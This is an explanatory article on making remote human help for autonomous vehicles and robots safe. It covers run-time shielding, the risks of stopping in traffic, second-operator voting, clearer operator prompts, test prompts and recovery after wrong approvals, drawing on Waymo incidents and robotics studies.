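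A robot that asks for help because it cannot perceive a hazard often cannot check the operator's answer about that hazard either. Suppose a robot's check catches 99 percent of hazards overall but only half of the hazards that make it ask for help. If operators wrongly approve 5 percent of dangerous requests, 2.5 percent of all dangerous requests will end in an unsafe action, whereas an engineer who relied on the 99 percent figure would expect 0.05 percent. Waymo says it confirms in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but a useful test of this check would need scenes in which the car was unsure enough to ask for help.

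If a stricter check made the car reject every answer that contradicted its sensors, the car would never drive over SAE's empty bag, and there would be no point in asking anyone. As a compromise, the car can weigh the answer against its own estimate, as in the earlier example where a car that estimated a 90 percent chance that the signals were on stayed put after a "No". That works only if the car's estimates are good. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports violations in Atlanta as well as Austin, most of them after the software fix, so the cars' estimates about school buses are also in doubt.

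Some checks still work when the operator is wrong because they don't depend on the hazard the operator was asked about. A car can brake for a child who runs out from behind a bus, whatever the operator said about the bus. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which catches some late answers. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an operator confirms it, so an operator who wrongly denies the collision should not keep them driving.

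Force limits are another safeguard. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipe joints in places such as nuclear facilities. Its controller discards any commanded position that is too far from the arm's current one, and it lets the arm yield when it meets resistance. This protection works even if the camera and the operator are both wrong about where the bolt is. The researchers pushed the tool onto a misaligned bolt 20 times with the yielding controller and 20 times with a rigid one. The average peak force was 50 newtons with the yielding controller and 163 with the rigid one. Excessive force triggered a safety stop in every rigid trial and in none of the yielding ones.

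### Shielding

Run-time shielding applies a similar idea to every action. The robot always keeps a backup action available, such as braking to a stop, and overrides any command that would remove that option.

For example, a car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose an operator's answer leads the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. It would travel 11 metres, reach 12 m/s and then need another 14.4 metres to stop, for a total of 25.4 metres. The shield allows this if the road is clear for 30 metres, but if only 20 metres are clear, it makes the car brake immediately, while there is still room to stop.

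Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, developed a shield for robots that share the road with human drivers. Before each action, it calculates where the robot would be next and whether it could still brake safely from there. The other driver is moving too, so the calculation covers every position that driver could reach under three assumptions:

- The driver always tries to avoid a crash.
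- The driver allows for the possibility that the robot will brake gently.
- A driver who can't be sure of staying safe slows down by at least a minimum rate, and may also steer within set limits.

If these assumptions hold and the robot starts from a safe state, the proof rules out a collision. Inala and colleagues call this "safety modulo fault", where a fault is any human behaviour outside the assumptions.

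The researchers tested the shield in simulated merges, crossings and left turns. It supervised a deliberately aggressive controller that ignored other drivers and headed straight for its goal. They compared this with a more careful controller that predicted where the other driver would go. With simulated drivers, over 100 runs per result, the shielded robot was always safe and reached its goal faster than the careful controller, which was sometimes unsafe. Then 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was still faster, but the careful controller was somewhat safer.

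The researchers had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as was safe with simulated drivers, and some real people probably behaved in ways that violated its assumptions. They suggest using data from real drivers to choose more cautious settings. The shield's assumptions about people need to be tested with real people, as does KnowNo's assumption that human help is accurate.

The person in these experiments is another road user, but the shield can supervise any controller, including one that follows an operator's answers. The shield would not have stopped the car in Austin, because the safety rule in the experiments only forbids collisions, and the car hit nothing. To enforce a rule against passing a bus with active signals, the shield would need to know whether the signals were active, which was the question the car had sent to the operator. A designer could instead base the rule on how uncertain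 the car remains after the operator answers. For example, the shield could block the car from passing a stopped bus unless the probability that the bus's signals are active is then below 1 percent.

### When stopping is dangerous

A shield is only as safe as its backup action, which usually ends in a stop. The NTSB reports that after the collision with a child in Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped in a traffic lane and moved to the kerb only later, with directions from an operator. Lung and Carlson (2026) recall in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during the San Francisco power failure.

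Interiano writes that an Aurora truck that gets no reply would, for example, pull off the freeway. Motional's vehicles wait in a safe state, and the company may send staff to help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that such plans depend on the vehicle getting off the road unaided, which a car stuck behind an obstacle may be unable to do.

The designer has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of driving on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stopped in a lane of a fast road has a 0.1 percent chance per minute of being hit, and that help takes five minutes to arrive. Waiting carries a risk of about 0.5 percent. If driving on carries a 0.3 percent risk of an equally serious crash, the car should drive on. In a car park, where a stopped car is in little danger, the same 0.3 percent risk is a good reason to wait.

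Inala and colleagues tested two backup actions for places where a simple stop would be dangerous or illegal. On a highway, the robot pulled over towards the shoulder. At a junction, it finished crossing before it braked. In tests with simulated drivers, the shielded robot was always safe with both actions. With the junction action, it never stopped in the junction and took only slightly longer to reach its goal. They did not test either action with real people.

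If a robot stops whenever the operator refuses an action, wrong refusals reduce the time it can work. Suppose it asks permission for ten safe actions per hour of work, the operator wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, and each refusal stops the robot for 12 minutes. It then loses 6 minutes for every hour of work, so it is available about 91 percent of the time. If the operator wrongly refuses 20 percent, availability falls to about 71 percent. After a refusal, the robot should look for another route, get a better view or ask someone else.

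### A second operator

For the most dangerous decisions, a system could ask two operators and act only if both approve. If each wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe actions, both approve only 0.25 percent of them, provided their errors are independent. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin relate this kind of calculation to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and a threat gets through only where the holes line up. They call adding layers the simplest way to reduce harmful errors, but they report no experiment measuring how much it helps.

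Two operators are more likely to fail together if their errors have a shared cause. Suppose each operator errs in 5 percent of cases, and a tenth of those errors come from something that misleads both, such as a badly placed camera. Both then fail in 0.5 percent of cases for that reason and in another 0.2 percent by coincidence. The total of 0.7 percent is still a large improvement on 5 percent, but even if ten operators had to approve, the rate would not fall below 0.5 percent, because the shared cause would mislead all of them.

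A second operator also increases wrong refusals, because either person can block a safe action. The table assumes that each operator wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe actions, and that both operators share a tenth of those errors too.

| Approval needed from | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two operators | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| At least two of three operators | 1.1% | 1.1% |

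A majority vote needs a third operator only when the first two disagree, in about 9 percent of cases, so it takes little more work than asking two people. It still roughly doubles the number of answers compared with asking one person, and a fleet whose operators are already busy 80 percent of the time could not manage that for every question. The fleet could reserve majority votes for questions where a wrong approval could kill someone.

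Breast screening provides some evidence that the method works. Many programmes have two specialists read each X-ray image, and a third settles disagreements. A 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that, with this approach, readers detected somewhat more cancers than a single reader did and called fewer women back for further tests. These specialists usually have more time and sharper images than robot operators, so the benefit for robots may differ.

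The Austin incident shows how two operators could make the same mistake for the same reason. In the NTSB's account, other vehicles drove past the bus, and someone who saw them might conclude that the bus's signals were off. Nobody has established that this misled the operator, but a second operator with the same video would have seen the same traffic. Operators judge more independently if they have different camera views and can't see each other's answers.

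When the robot combines several answers, it should allow for errors that share a cause. If a car is 90 percent sure that a bus's signals are on, two independent "No" answers lower its confidence to 2.4 percent. If a tenth of the errors share a cause, the same answers lower its confidence only to 6.5 percent.

### Asking a better question

Two operators can both misread an unclear question. The Austin prompt would have been clearer as two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its red lights or stop arms were active. If the operator then said it was not a school bus, but the car's software had classified it as one with near certainty, the car could query that specific answer.

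The answer buttons could also be labeled with the vehicle's next action, "wait" or "drive past", instead of "yes" and "no". Some companies already show operators the vehicle's plan. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with their request, and Zoox's tool shows the robotaxi's intended actions, according to the company's letter.

Before a risky action, the system could confirm the operator's answer by asking the opposite question, such as "Is it legal to pass this vehicle now?" An operator who had clicked "No" by accident would probably contradict themselves and reveal the slip. An operator who mistakenly believed the signals were off would answer both questions consistently, so the check would miss the error. If slips and misreadings each cause half of a 5 percent error rate, the extra question can't bring the rate below 2.5 percent. None of the companies' letters compares error rates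 for different wordings, so the size of these benefits is unknown.

Showing operators more of the scene has better evidence behind it. For example, boxes around road users reduced collisions in an experiment by Schrank and colleagues. For a school bus, a short video clip would be better than a still picture, because a single frame can show a flashing light while it is off. A close-up of the stop arm and a timestamp would also help. It is best to leave out the robot's preferred answer, because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

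Operators don't always notice what is on the screen. Pagliara and colleagues had an operator steer the bolting arm by hand in 20 trials. In the only trial that failed, the arm collided with itself. The interface showed the arm's full posture, but the operator was unaware of the problem.

### Test prompts

A company can measure an operator's error rate by mixing prompts with known answers into the operator's normal work. These prompts also let the operator see hazards more often, which helps because people miss more hazards when they rarely see them.

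Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the effect this could have. The operator in the earlier example, who tries to be right as often as possible, misses 54 percent of hazards when 1 percent of prompts contain one. Adding five test hazards to every 100 real prompts raises the share of prompts with hazards to 5.7 percent. If the operator adjusts their threshold to match, they miss only 31 percent of hazards, but false alarms rise from 0.1 to 0.8 percent of harmless scenes and the operator has 5 percent more prompts to answer.

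Experiments with simulated baggage screening support this approach. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues interrupted the task with short periods of retraining in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. Afterwards, people stayed more alert even when targets were rare again. Several other attempts to make them more cautious about rare targets had failed. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

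Test prompts also speed up measurement. An operator would see 300 test hazards in about 6,300 prompts, whereas seeing 300 real hazards would take 30,000 prompts. The tests have to look like real requests, or operators will be careful only when they recognise a test. Answers to tests must never reach a vehicle, and the company should pause the tests when real requests are queuing.

The companies already have material they could use for test prompts. Waymo trains its operators with recordings of real events, and Zoox says it regularly tests its operators. The companies' letters do not say whether any of them puts test prompts into live work.

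### Recovery after a wrong answer

If a wrong answer gets past all these defences, someone or something has to notice it in time to act. Pagliara and colleagues tested this with a system that divides bolt tightening into six steps and waits for the operator's approval after each one. If something goes wrong, the system can return to the last safe state, and the operator can then repeat the step or take manual control.

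In the test, the robot's estimate of the bolt's position was wrong by about 4 centimetres. The researchers assumed that the operator would miss this error at the checkpoint and approve the next step. As the arm moved, the operator saw on the camera that it was heading for the wrong place, stopped it and guided it to the bolt by remote control. The researchers planned both the missed error and its later discovery, so the test shows that an operator can recover from a wrong approval after noticing it, but not how often operators would notice.

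The 20 trials with manual steering tested a later stage of recovery, in which the operator tightened the bolt as if the tool's motor had failed. The operator succeeded 19 times, so that person's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 percent. The same experienced operator did all the trials, and the researchers plan a study with more people. After the robot had stopped, the operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds to take manual control.

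The arm can wait safely during those seconds, but a car that has wrongly driven off may pass the bus before anyone can intervene. Setting off slowly leaves more time. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 0.4 metres from 2 metres per second, but needs 18 metres from 30 mph. The car should also keep checking the signals as it moves, and treat the operator's approval as valid for only a few metres at a time. In Austin, the bus's stop arms were still out as the car went past, so checking again at close range might have made it stop. The NTSB has not said what the car's sensors detected at that point.

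Companies can also use an operator's wrong answer to prevent later errors. May Mobility does this with its training exercises. Aurora investigates why an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Neither company reports whether its operators make fewer errors afterwards.
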